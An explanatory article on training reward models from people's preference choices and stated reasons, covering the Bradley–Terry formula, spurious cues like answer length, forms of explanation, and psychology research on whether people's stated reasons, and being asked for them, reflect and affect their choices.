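# Learning from people's explanations of their preferences

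## What a reason adds to a preference label

Learning from explanations of preferences is an area of machine learning in which people compare two items, pick the better one and say why. The choice becomes a label, and the reason, if recorded in a usable form, becomes extra training data. Researchers have tried this with text classifiers, robots and the models that score chatbot answers. A label alone leaves out most of what the rater noticed while comparing the items, and a reason can supply some of it. But people do not always know why they chose as they did, and some learning algorithms cannot use a reason even when it is true.

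### Comparisons, scores and the Bradley–Terry formula

A preference comparison is a judgment that one of two items is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants read a query with two answers side by side, chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and could add a note explaining the choice. Comparisons are popular because they are easier to make than grades. A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 (numbers from the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026) but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. These judgments can change, however. When ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

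A reward model is trained on many such judgments to give any item a score, r. In language-model training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers that score well. Errors in the reward model therefore carry over to every language model trained against it.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces back to the matching of players in games:

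P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 0.50 probability of being chosen, and an option that scores 2 higher than the other has a probability of 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable, by minimizing −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) summed over the pairs. This loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if the preferences have this form, minimizing the loss recovers the right probabilities, but only for the kinds of pairs that occur in the data.

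A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one, so its output can include reasons. But its training often rewards only the final verdict, which a model can get right by luck when there are two options. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that 20 to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques.

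### What the labels leave open

Suppose a rater compares answers to factual questions, and suppose two features describe each answer: accuracy and length. The score is a weighted sum of the two. In every training pair the preferred answer is both more accurate and longer, by one unit each, so the feature difference is (1, 1) and the score gap is just the sum of the weights. Now take a new pair, a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one, with difference (1, −1). Three sets of weights give these probabilities for the more accurate answer:

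| Weights (accuracy, length) | Training pairs | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The three fit the training data equally well and disagree completely about the new pair. A thousand more training pairs of the same kind would not help, since each one constrains only the sum. Ordinary training that starts from zero adds the same amount to both weights at every step, so it lands on an even split and a coin toss. (Strictly, with labels this one-sided the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and something like a penalty on large weights has to stop them at a total of 2. The split stays even regardless.)

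If the rater adds "because it was accurate", that rules out the weights (0, 2). Ruling out (1, 1) as well requires an assumption, because the rater has said nothing about length. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) draws this assumption from the way people talk, since someone who lists the features that mattered implies that the others did not. Under that assumption, length gets a weight of zero and only (2, 0) remains.

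Length in this example is a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. Real reward models have also tracked length independently of quality, from the first language-model applications to the present, according to studies collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Earlier, in reinforcement learning, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) identified such distractor features as one reason a learned reward can go wrong.

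Features in real data are rarely perfectly correlated, so it matters how much a partial correlation hurts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, built training sets in which an answer's truthfulness and how well it followed instructions were correlated to a chosen degree, with the true reward a fixed mix of the two. At a correlation of 0.9, the reward model picked the right answer in 67.6% of new pairs like the training ones, but in only 57.8% of pairs where the correlation was reversed. With uncorrelated training data, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on is 0.63, so a substantial correlation is not unusual. They also suggest asking users for rationales, though mainly to address a related problem, which is that users want different things and one cannot tell from the label which objective a given user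 had in mind.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that more data would not stop a model from learning irrelevant cues. They study direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their simplified setting, this amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. A cue generally gains weight there if it differs on average between winners and losers or correlates with the features that matter, and adding pairs from the same source does not remove that weight. In their hotel test, price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with it. A small language model chose correctly 92% of the time on familiar data and 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed. The companion post *Tie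 training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports that another network's accuracy under reversal stayed near 25% as training pairs increased from 2,000 to 128,000.

The word "generally" matters in that theorem. If a Bradley–Terry model on the relevant features alone produced the labels, and the learner can observe those features, then enough varied data drives the weight on length to zero. Logistic regression ordinarily behaves this way, and this agrees with the recovery result of Pukdee and colleagues. The weight persists when length helps predict the label even after accounting for accuracy. This happens when the model is bad at detecting accuracy or when the raters lean toward long answers, both of which seem likely in practice.

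Developers can't simply remove the effect of length either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which balancing the training data for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* that a long answer may win one comparison for being comprehensive and a short one may win the next for being concise. A reason attached to each pair can distinguish these cases, which a blanket correction for length cannot do.

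### The forms an explanation can take

A rater compares two answers to the question "When did the Titanic sink?" Answer A gives 15 April 1912 and two sentences of background. Answer B is "In 1915." The rater prefers A and could give several reasons why.

A *highlight* marks the words "15 April 1912". It shows where the evidence is, so the learner has grounds to discount the background sentences. The marked words are correct and specific, and they contain digits, but the highlight does not show which of these properties made them count.

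A *named feature* identifies the property behind a preference. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), people watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot crossing rough ground, chose one, and ticked tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". A tag applies however the feature shows up, but tags can cover only the features that somebody thought to list. A tag on its own may also lack a direction, since "length" could mean that the person liked the answer for being long or for being short. Peng and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by also asking which item the person prefers on each feature.

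An explanation that states a *rule*, such as "an answer with the right date beats an answer with the wrong one", applies to more than the pair that prompted it. Someone can write the rule as a labeling function, a small program that votes on the pairs the rule applies to and abstains on the rest, and use it to label pairs that nobody has compared. A mistake in the rule then recurs on every pair the rule applies to.

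An *edited example* changes only "1912" to "1915" in answer A. This is a counterfactual edit, a minimal change that turns a right answer into a wrong one. The original and edited versions form a new pair with difference (1, 0). If the rater prefers the original as strongly as before, the accuracy weight must be 2, and since the two weights sum to 2, the length weight must be 0. This requires no assumption about features the rater didn't mention. Editing can also target spurious features. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) take a preferred response, alter only its spurious features, and train on the two versions as a tie, which pulls the weights on those features toward zero. In both cases the explanation is more labeled data, and the standard loss applies. However, the editor has to know what to change and be able to change it without altering anything else.

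*Free text* can hold all of this: "A has the right date. The background is nice, but I didn't need it." Here the rater names one feature that mattered and one that didn't, and could have added a condition ("for a school essay I'd want the background"). But free text has to be interpreted. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a language model to break raters' paragraphs into single checkable points before training on them. Just and colleagues had a language model write the reasons, given the two answers and the label. Those reasons may be sensible, but they don't come from the person who chose.

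### Driver, good reason, useful training data

People who disagree about whether explanations are worth collecting often mix up three questions. Is the stated reason the feature that actually moved the choice? Does it bear on which item is better? Does training on it improve predictions, compared with training on the same examples with labels alone?

One can test whether a feature drives a choice by changing the feature and seeing whether the choice changes. This gives fairly clear results for a reward model, because anyone can run the model again on edited text. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the supposed reason to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks that the first score rises and the second falls. Explanations proposed by the language model GPT-4o passed both checks only 35 to 38% of the time, across three reward models. The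 test is noisier with people. If someone reverses a third of their choices within three days, a single reversal after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it.

Whether a reason is good depends on the items and the task, and a correct verdict does not show that the reason behind it is good. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to write ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same set of ads as the human expert, citing the emoji and the heading that said the ads were under 100 characters. But it missed all four of the expert's points, including that the losing ads omitted the product's name and exceeded the limit. The larger o3 chose the same set and identified three of the four points.

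In the accuracy-and-length example, too, a rater can give a good reason that isn't why they made the choice. Suppose a rater chooses by length, with true weights (0, 2), but sincerely says "it was accurate". Psychologists call this confabulation, and they have evidence that it happens. A learner that takes the explanation at face value adopts weights (2, 0) and gives the short accurate answer a probability of 0.88, when this rater would choose it with probability 0.12. Training on labels alone would have given 0.50. The explanation has made the model worse at predicting the rater but better at picking accurate answers, and whether that is an improvement depends on which of the two was the goal.

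A more self-aware rater who weighs answers the same way says "because it was longer". That reason did cause the choice. It is a poor reason to prefer an answer to a factual question, but a model trained on it predicts the rater's next choice very well.

A rater's reason can be sincere and correct and still add nothing to the label. If a rater says "it was accurate", but the training set already contains many short accurate answers that beat long inaccurate ones, the labels alone determine how much weight to give accuracy and length. The reason would also add nothing if the model couldn't tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

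### Choices for someone planning to collect explanations

The order matters, because each decision narrows the later ones.

1. Decide what the model should predict: the raters' own choices, or which item meets some standard. The confabulating rater helps with one and hurts the other.
2. Look for features that rise and fall together in the planned pairs. If it is cheap to find or write pairs in which they separate, plain comparisons on those pairs may do the job of a reason.
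3. Choose who explains. Only the person who made the choice can report on its driver, and that report still needs checking. An expert or a language model can supply good reasons, which is a different thing.
4. Decide when to ask, since being asked may change the choice itself. Leaving some pairs without the question makes any such change measurable.
5. Pick the form according to what is unknown. Tags suit a task whose features are already on a list, edits suit features that someone can alter cleanly, and free text is for when nobody yet knows what the raters care about.
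6. Settle what silence means. An unmentioned feature might be irrelevant everywhere, irrelevant in this pair only, or merely unmentioned. Peng and colleagues take the middle course as the more cautious way to generate extra data.
7. Before training, set aside test pairs in which the cue and the real feature disagree, and compare against label-only training on those. On test pairs that resemble the training pairs, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both score 0.88, and the explanation will look worthless even if it worked.

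## Whether people's stated reasons are what drove their choice

A rater who writes "I chose A because it was accurate" is claiming that accuracy helped cause the choice, and that they might have chosen differently if A had been less accurate. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people know enough about their own thinking to make such claims. The skeptical case comes mainly from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Parts of that case have held up badly, but the rest is still a problem for anyone who collects people's reasons.

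### The stockings and the observers

Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and when asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a "worried glance at the interviewer". (The finding was an accident. The original plan had been to manipulate how the garments smelled.)

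People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film no lower than students who watched without the noise, but 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

People can be wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that this is because people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly make someone like a pair of stockings, without looking back at their own thinking at all. If so, an onlooker with the same everyday theories but no access to the chooser's mind should come up with the same reasons.

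Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read one long application for a job as a crisis counselor. The experimenters varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who saw no application guessed how such details would affect someone's ratings. The experimenters measured the true effect of a detail as the difference between the average rating with it and the average rating without it.

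| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers knew what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the observers knew it just as well (0.98). For the other ratings, the readers' reports were strongly related to the observers' guesses but only weakly to the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same theories, which are right about intelligence because the culture has clear rules about what makes a person seem intelligent. On this view, giving the correct reason for a judgment isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

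They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would matter were no better than the participants'. They also granted that people might have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that their findings did not show that people could never be accurate.

### What the critics got right

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that the argument defined causes in a way that made them inaccessible to participants. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), apply this objection to the stockings. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and prefers the current pair if it is no worse than the one before. If the pairs are identical, the shopper prefers each new one and ends up choosing the last, which is on the right.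 The shopper has judged quality at every step and is correct to say so. Similarly, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one has not been unconsciously influenced by its being Thursday. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, makes the related argument that skeptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

This defends the shopper's honesty better than it defends using the stated reason as training data. Position and quality both drive the choice, since rearranging the table would have changed which pair the shopper chose, and a hole in the last pair presumably would have too. "I go by quality" is therefore a fair account of how the shopper chooses, but "This pair has a finer knit" is false, since the pairs were the same. A learner could safely put some weight on quality in general, but if it treated the explanation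 as evidence about these particular stockings, it would learn a difference that doesn't exist. It would also learn nothing about the effect of position, which a developer would want to know about.

The comparison with observers is weaker evidence. Smith and Miller criticized the statistical tests, reanalyzed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, and found clear evidence that people did have access to their own mental processes. The correlations in the table are also imprecise, because each rests on only five averages, one per detail. With five points, a correlation of 0.14 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.85 to 0.91. Each reader also saw only one application, so the experiment could not measure how much weight any one person gave each detail. If one reader finds clumsiness endearing, another finds it off-putting, and both say so, averaging their answers hides that both were right.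 Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that the match between participants and observers confounds the test, and that participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to call for.

Smith and Miller also called Nisbett and Wilson's theory unfalsifiable, because a correct report can always be explained as a lucky guess. That seems too harsh, since Nisbett and Wilson say it would count against their theory if a person explained their own judgment more accurately than an observer can. Newell and Shanks cite several later experiments in which people did.

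The way a researcher asks matters too. In their 1980 work on verbal reports, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished what people say while they work on a task from what they answer when an experimenter questions them afterward. Newell and Shanks draw on this tradition for their own standards, which require the question to come right away and to concern information that the person actually used. The person should also have the same cues available as when choosing, and embarrassment should not affect the answer. They find that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails these standards, and conclude that there is little convincing evidence for such influences. Dijksterhuis, van Knippenberg and colleagues (2014) replied that this conclusion rests on a "biased sampling of the literature".

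### Stated weights against fitted weights

A more direct test works on one person at a time. The researcher collects many judgments from that person, describes each item by its features, and finds the weights that best reproduce the judgments:

judgment = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error,

where each x is a feature of the item. For choices between two items, the weighted sum of feature differences goes into the Bradley–Terry formula instead. The person then states how much each feature mattered, for example by dividing 100 points among them, and the researcher correlates the stated weights with the fitted ones.

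Early studies found that people's stated reasons were a poor guide to what drove their judgments. Paul Slovic and colleagues (1972) had 13 stockbrokers evaluate stocks described by eight indicators. The weights the brokers said they gave the indicators correlated at only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their evaluations. Each indicator was the most important one according to at least one broker. People in such studies tended to overstate their reliance on minor features and understate their reliance on major ones.

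Newell and Shanks review this work and give several reasons it may underrate how well people know what drives their judgments. The fitted weights come from every judgment, while people state their weights only once, at the end. The word "important" is also ambiguous. A broker asked which features were important may answer with what makes a stock valuable instead of what influenced their own rating. Finally, experimenters often break up the natural correlations between features so that they can estimate each weight separately. A doctor who treats being overweight and having high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because they usually occur together, may rely on one in some cases and the other in the rest. The regression then gives each sign a moderate weight, even though the doctor calls both very important.

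People are better at recognizing their weights than at stating them. Harries and colleagues (2000) went back to doctors who had made prescription decisions about 130 hypothetical patients ten months earlier. Each doctor saw twelve bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the three that looked most like theirs. Their three picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The doctors therefore knew something about their weights, but much less than they would need to write them down. In the studies that introduced this recognition test, fitted weights predicted new judgments better than stated weights did for almost everyone. But when another team used structured interviews to get flight instructors to state their policies, the stated policies predicted better than the fitted ones for 12 of 19 instructors.

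The best recent evidence is more favorable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described in a table of nine attributes. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. The researchers also allowed for the possibility that people used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute or counting which option was better on more attributes. A full weighted sum of the attributes, which past work had assumed everyone used, best described only 40% of people.

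Stated and fitted weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had an easy task, because they used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without the people who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers described the home task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

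Morris and colleagues then ran a demanding version of the observer test. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer for inferring the weights accurately. The observers still did worse than the participants, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. For this kind of choice, then, Morris and colleagues found the result that Nisbett and Wilson said would count against them. It doesn't prove that people introspect, since they may be drawing on memories of earlier choices or on private theories about themselves. A data collector can mostly ignore that distinction, because the stated weights carried information that a motivated observer failed to get from 100 choices. Real raters seldom make 100 choices over the same nine attributes, so their stated weights could stand in for labels that nobody has collected.

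Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits measured predicted who would be accurate, including people's own ratings of how well they understand themselves. Asking annotators how well they understand themselves is therefore not a promising way to select them.

In a student thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) found a much weaker match between people's stated reasons and their choices. Only 12.9% of the 471 participants named the feature with the largest weight in a model fitted to their choices, while random guessing among the nine features would give 11.1%. However, each person made only 27 choices, and simulations by Morris and colleagues indicated that measuring nine weights took about 100. Some of the mismatch probably comes from errors in the fitted weights, though it's hard to say how much.

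People seem to have good insight into their choices when the features have names, are in plain view and are the sort of thing that ought to matter, and when they are asked soon after choosing. It also helps to have learned explicit rules, as brokers and doctors have. People have poor insight into what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgment, such as the order of the items or the contrast with whatever came just before, and into the influence of things that didn't happen. A rater comparing two chatbot answers can probably report that a wrong date put them off, but is less likely to notice that an answer seemed good because the previous one was very bad. Chatbot answers also don't come with a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues expect influences to be harder to report without one.

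### Swapping the choice

All of these studies have to estimate statistically what drove people's choices. The choice blindness method avoids this by switching the chosen option after the person has made the choice. In the 2005 study that introduced the method, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly gave them the other one, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had never made. A reason that cites something only the substituted face has cannot be what drove the choice, so researchers can rule it out without a statistical estimate. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues connected the method to Nisbett and Wilson's paper, which they said was perhaps the most cited in consciousness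 studies but had no research program continuing it.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

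Language-model raters, whose work Wu then checked by hand, sorted the justifications by which answer they drew on:

| Type of justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected: objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall: fits the answer they really chose | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen answer had |
| Accepted: fits the substituted answer | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
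| Generic: fits either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one Accepted case, a participant was shown two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose the one that explained the link to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which states that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky apart from the moon and sun. The participant praised this statement as specific and accurate. That reason cannot have driven the choice, because the statement does not appear in the chosen answer.

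People do sometimes make up a justification to fit whatever answer is on the screen, but the Accepted group is about a fifth of the swapped trials, far less than 91%. Among the undetected justifications specific enough to trace, 62% matched the answer the person had picked. These people seem to have remembered what they liked and written it down without mentioning that the page showed something else. The feature they remembered may not have driven their choice, but it at least belongs to the answer they chose. The detection figure may also understate how much people noticed, since nine participants who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward.

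Wu's participants clicked on an answer, and the software swapped it on the following page, after the choice. Participants did not report 91% of these deliberate swaps, but that figure doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong, because an ordinary annotation pipeline doesn't swap answers. Wu argues that people who notice a swap and keep quiet produce "the same corrupted training signal", but that is true only if something has already corrupted the signal. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on randomly flipped labels and found that flipping about 16% of them for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. This measures the damage wrong labels would do but doesn't estimate how common they are. The human study offers more direct evidence on label quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing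 labels on only 56.1% of pairs. That rate is low, but it measures disagreement between people.

If a software bug showed annotators the answer they had rejected next to the explanation box, most of them would probably explain it as if they had chosen it, and the explanations would not reliably expose the bug. Keeping both answers in view while people write would presumably help, and Wu notes that professional platforms often do this.

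Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't reliably solve this either. In a calm follow-up message, Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted this claim between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of the objections depended on the models rereading their earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

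### What annotators read, and how consistently they explain

A passage that the rater never read cannot have driven their choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs, so annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair. They skipped more words in the answers they rejected (about 22 on average, against 16 in the ones they chose), and the skipped words clustered toward the end. An annotator who complains that the rejected answer "never mentions the side effects" may therefore have stopped reading before the paragraph that covers them.

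Annotators went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials, most often to the answer they ended up choosing. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to the chosen answer last. De Langis and colleagues read this as a final check before submitting. It also means that many annotators have just refreshed their memory of the winner's good points when the question about reasons arrives, whether or not those points decided the matter. That would favor plausible reasons over true ones, although nobody in this study tested it. (Unlike the stocking shoppers, these annotators showed no detectable preference for either position.)

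Data on how annotators read can rule out a reason more easily than confirm one, because an annotator may linger on a sentence either because it is persuasive or because it is odd. In one recorded trial, the annotator spent a long time on a line about mayonnaise as a weapon and then chose the answer that contained it.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives grounds to doubt that people's reasons are arbitrary, just whatever comes to mind. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgment. With the influence of the sentences themselves reduced, a classifier could tell which annotator had produced a single label and explanation 57.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same annotator, it was right 96.4% of the time.

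So people explain themselves in stable, recognizable ways, but some of that stability is writing style, since one annotator wrote more and another used more words like "might". The classifier's input also included the labels, which could have helped it tell annotators apart because they favored different ones. A more fundamental problem is that people can be consistently wrong about their own reasons. If a rater always says "accuracy" but always chooses by length, consistency will not reveal the error.

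### Checking the reasons in a dataset

The most informative check for a whole dataset is to estimate from each rater's choices how much weight they give each feature, then compare those weights with their stated reasons. This needs many choices per person, on pairs where the features vary independently. Nisbett and Wilson suggested a useful control, which is to ask raters for their weights before they see any items, or ask what weights a typical rater would use. If those answers predict the fitted weights as well as the reasons given afterward do, the reasons add no information about the individual. A good match supports a rater's reasons in general, but doesn't show that the reason given for any one pair is accurate. The fit also covers only measured features. If two features, such as accuracy and length, rise and fall together across the pairs, the fit cannot separate their effects, so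 the check fails where a stated reason would have been most useful.

To test a stated reason, the collector can edit the feature it names and ask the rater again. If the rater chose A "because it has the right date", the collector can put a wrong date in A and show the pair again. Some pairs should be repeated unedited as a control, since people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave a different preference on about a third of repeated pairs. If 32% of choices change without an edit and 60% change with one, about 50 pairs in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If clearly more choices change with the edit than without it, this shows that the feature can affect the choice, but not that it was the only reason or the main one. An unchanged choice is harder to interpret, because A may have had a second advantage big enough to win without the first. Asking how strongly the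 rater prefers A, as well as which answer they prefer, recovers some of the missing information. Editing features the rater did not mention is also worthwhile, because people in the stockings study left out something that affected their choice.

Inserting a few swapped trials measures how readily annotators will justify whichever answer the page presents as their choice. Sorting the justifications as Wu did then gives a rough idea of how many are specific. The Generic ones are useless as rationales even if sincere, and they can be found without a swap by showing someone the two answers and the reason, but not the label, and asking which answer the reason describes. A high rate of Accepted justifications suggests a problem with the interface or with how much attention people are paying, but it cannot identify the false reasons on ordinary trials. The method also relies on deception, so participants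 need an explanation afterward, and the justifications from swapped trials have to stay out of the training data. Later choices need monitoring as well, because an unnoticed swap can change a person's later preferences.

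## How being asked for a reason changes the preference

Asking raters to explain their preferences can change what they prefer. Collecting explanations along with choices may therefore change the labels, and so the model, even if nobody trains on the explanations. Experiments have found both harmful and helpful effects. Writing down reasons led students to choose posters they liked less a few weeks later, but having to give a reason made crowd workers much better at judging web pages.

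### Jams, courses and posters

After running the stockings study with Nisbett, Timothy Wilson studied how looking for reasons affects a preference. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) describes someone who likes a Monet on sight. When this person tries to explain why, the easiest things to put into words are that some of the colors aren't very pleasing and that the subject is a haystack. The person then adopts the lower opinion these reasons imply, at least for a while.

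If a preference is modeled as a weighted sum of features, explaining it shifts weight toward the features that are easy to name. Suppose a Monet poster has 2 units of an atmosphere that is hard to describe, and a cat poster has 2 units of humor. A viewer normally gives atmosphere a weight of 1 and humor a weight of 0.5, so the posters score 2 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 0.73 probability that the viewer picks the Monet. If looking for reasons swaps the two weights, that probability drops to 0.27.

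On this account, the preference changes only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with the first reaction. Someone who likes the painting and says it's because of the nice colors will go on liking it, even if the colors weren't the cause. A confabulated reason can therefore leave the preference label unchanged.

In the best-known test, from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated five strawberry jams. Expert tasters at *Consumer Reports* had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments. Before rating, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about their major correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for the students who explained their taste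 in jam.

In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader excerpt from their book *Open Minded*, Newell and Shanks point out that most students in this study tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions of any, so they may not have remembered each taste clearly. In an early version, five students gave their reasons for each jam right after tasting it, and they agreed more with the experts, but five students are too few to settle the matter. The students' ratings also closely matched their written reasons. The reasons could have changed their opinions, or the students could just have wanted to look consistent.

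In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students read about nine psychology courses, and their preferences were compared with earlier students' opinions of the courses. AcaWiki's *Thinking Too Much* describes three groups: one wrote reasons for and against taking the courses, a second rated how much every piece of information affected their interest, and a third only read the information. Both the first and second groups were less likely than the third to register for the highly rated courses. But the effect was weaker for those who wrote reasons, and their ratings of the courses did not differ significantly from the readers' ratings. Wilson and Schooler attribute the stronger effect in the second group to evaluating many attributes, which makes the options look more alike. An annotation form that makes raters score each answer on a long checklist before choosing resembles this more harmful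 condition.

Expert opinion is an odd standard for taste, because someone who prefers the 44th-ranked jam isn't making a mistake. The poster study therefore measured how satisfied people later were with their own choices. Wilson and colleagues showed 43 women a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Twenty-one of the women wrote about their studies and career plans. The other 22 wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter threw their reasons in the trash in front of them. Everyone then rated the posters and, as a surprise gift, picked one to take home while nobody was watching. A caller asked them about the poster an average of 25 days later.

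| | Unasked | Asked for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters (1–9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of humorous posters (1–9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took home an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction (standardized) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

At the time, both groups liked the posters they picked about equally, so the disappointment developed afterward. Wilson and colleagues think that the humorous posters were easier to praise. People wrote roughly two reasons to like each humorous poster and one to dislike it, while their reasons about the art posters were more evenly split. In this account, the reasons later faded and people's earlier taste returned. Those who wrote reasons and took home a humorous poster should then have been the least satisfied, and they were, but there were only six of them.

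The study is small, and the 32-point gap in choices has a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 53 points. The shift in ratings came mainly from students who had taken few art courses. People who know a subject seem to have more consistent opinions about it, so any reason they think of is likely to support their first reaction. If that holds for annotation, asking for reasons is less likely to change experts' preferences than novices', but the difference between the two groups of students was only marginally significant.

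Giving reasons doesn't always shift a preference. In *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (Thorsteinson and Withrow, 2009), 153 students rated four apartments after different kinds of thinking, and one group spent four minutes listing reasons. The ratings did not differ significantly between groups. The students had learned about each apartment from 15 written facts, so nothing that mattered was hard to put into words. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about can openers, which people like for a few obvious reasons. Chatbot answers fall in between, since a wrong date is easier to name than a condescending tone.

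### Reasons for an audience

Wilson's students did not expect anyone to read their reasons, but annotators write for whoever is paying them, and expecting a reader has its own effects. Itamar Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied two ways in which the other options affect a choice between products. In the attraction effect, a product gains buyers when the seller adds a second product that is worse than it in every way. In the compromise effect, a product gains buyers when it becomes the middle option. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. Such choices are easy to defend by saying "it beats that one on everything" or "it's a sensible compromise." Raters who rank several chatbot answers at once face the same influence, because a slightly worse copy of answer B gives them a reason to pick B over A, although neither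 A nor B has changed.

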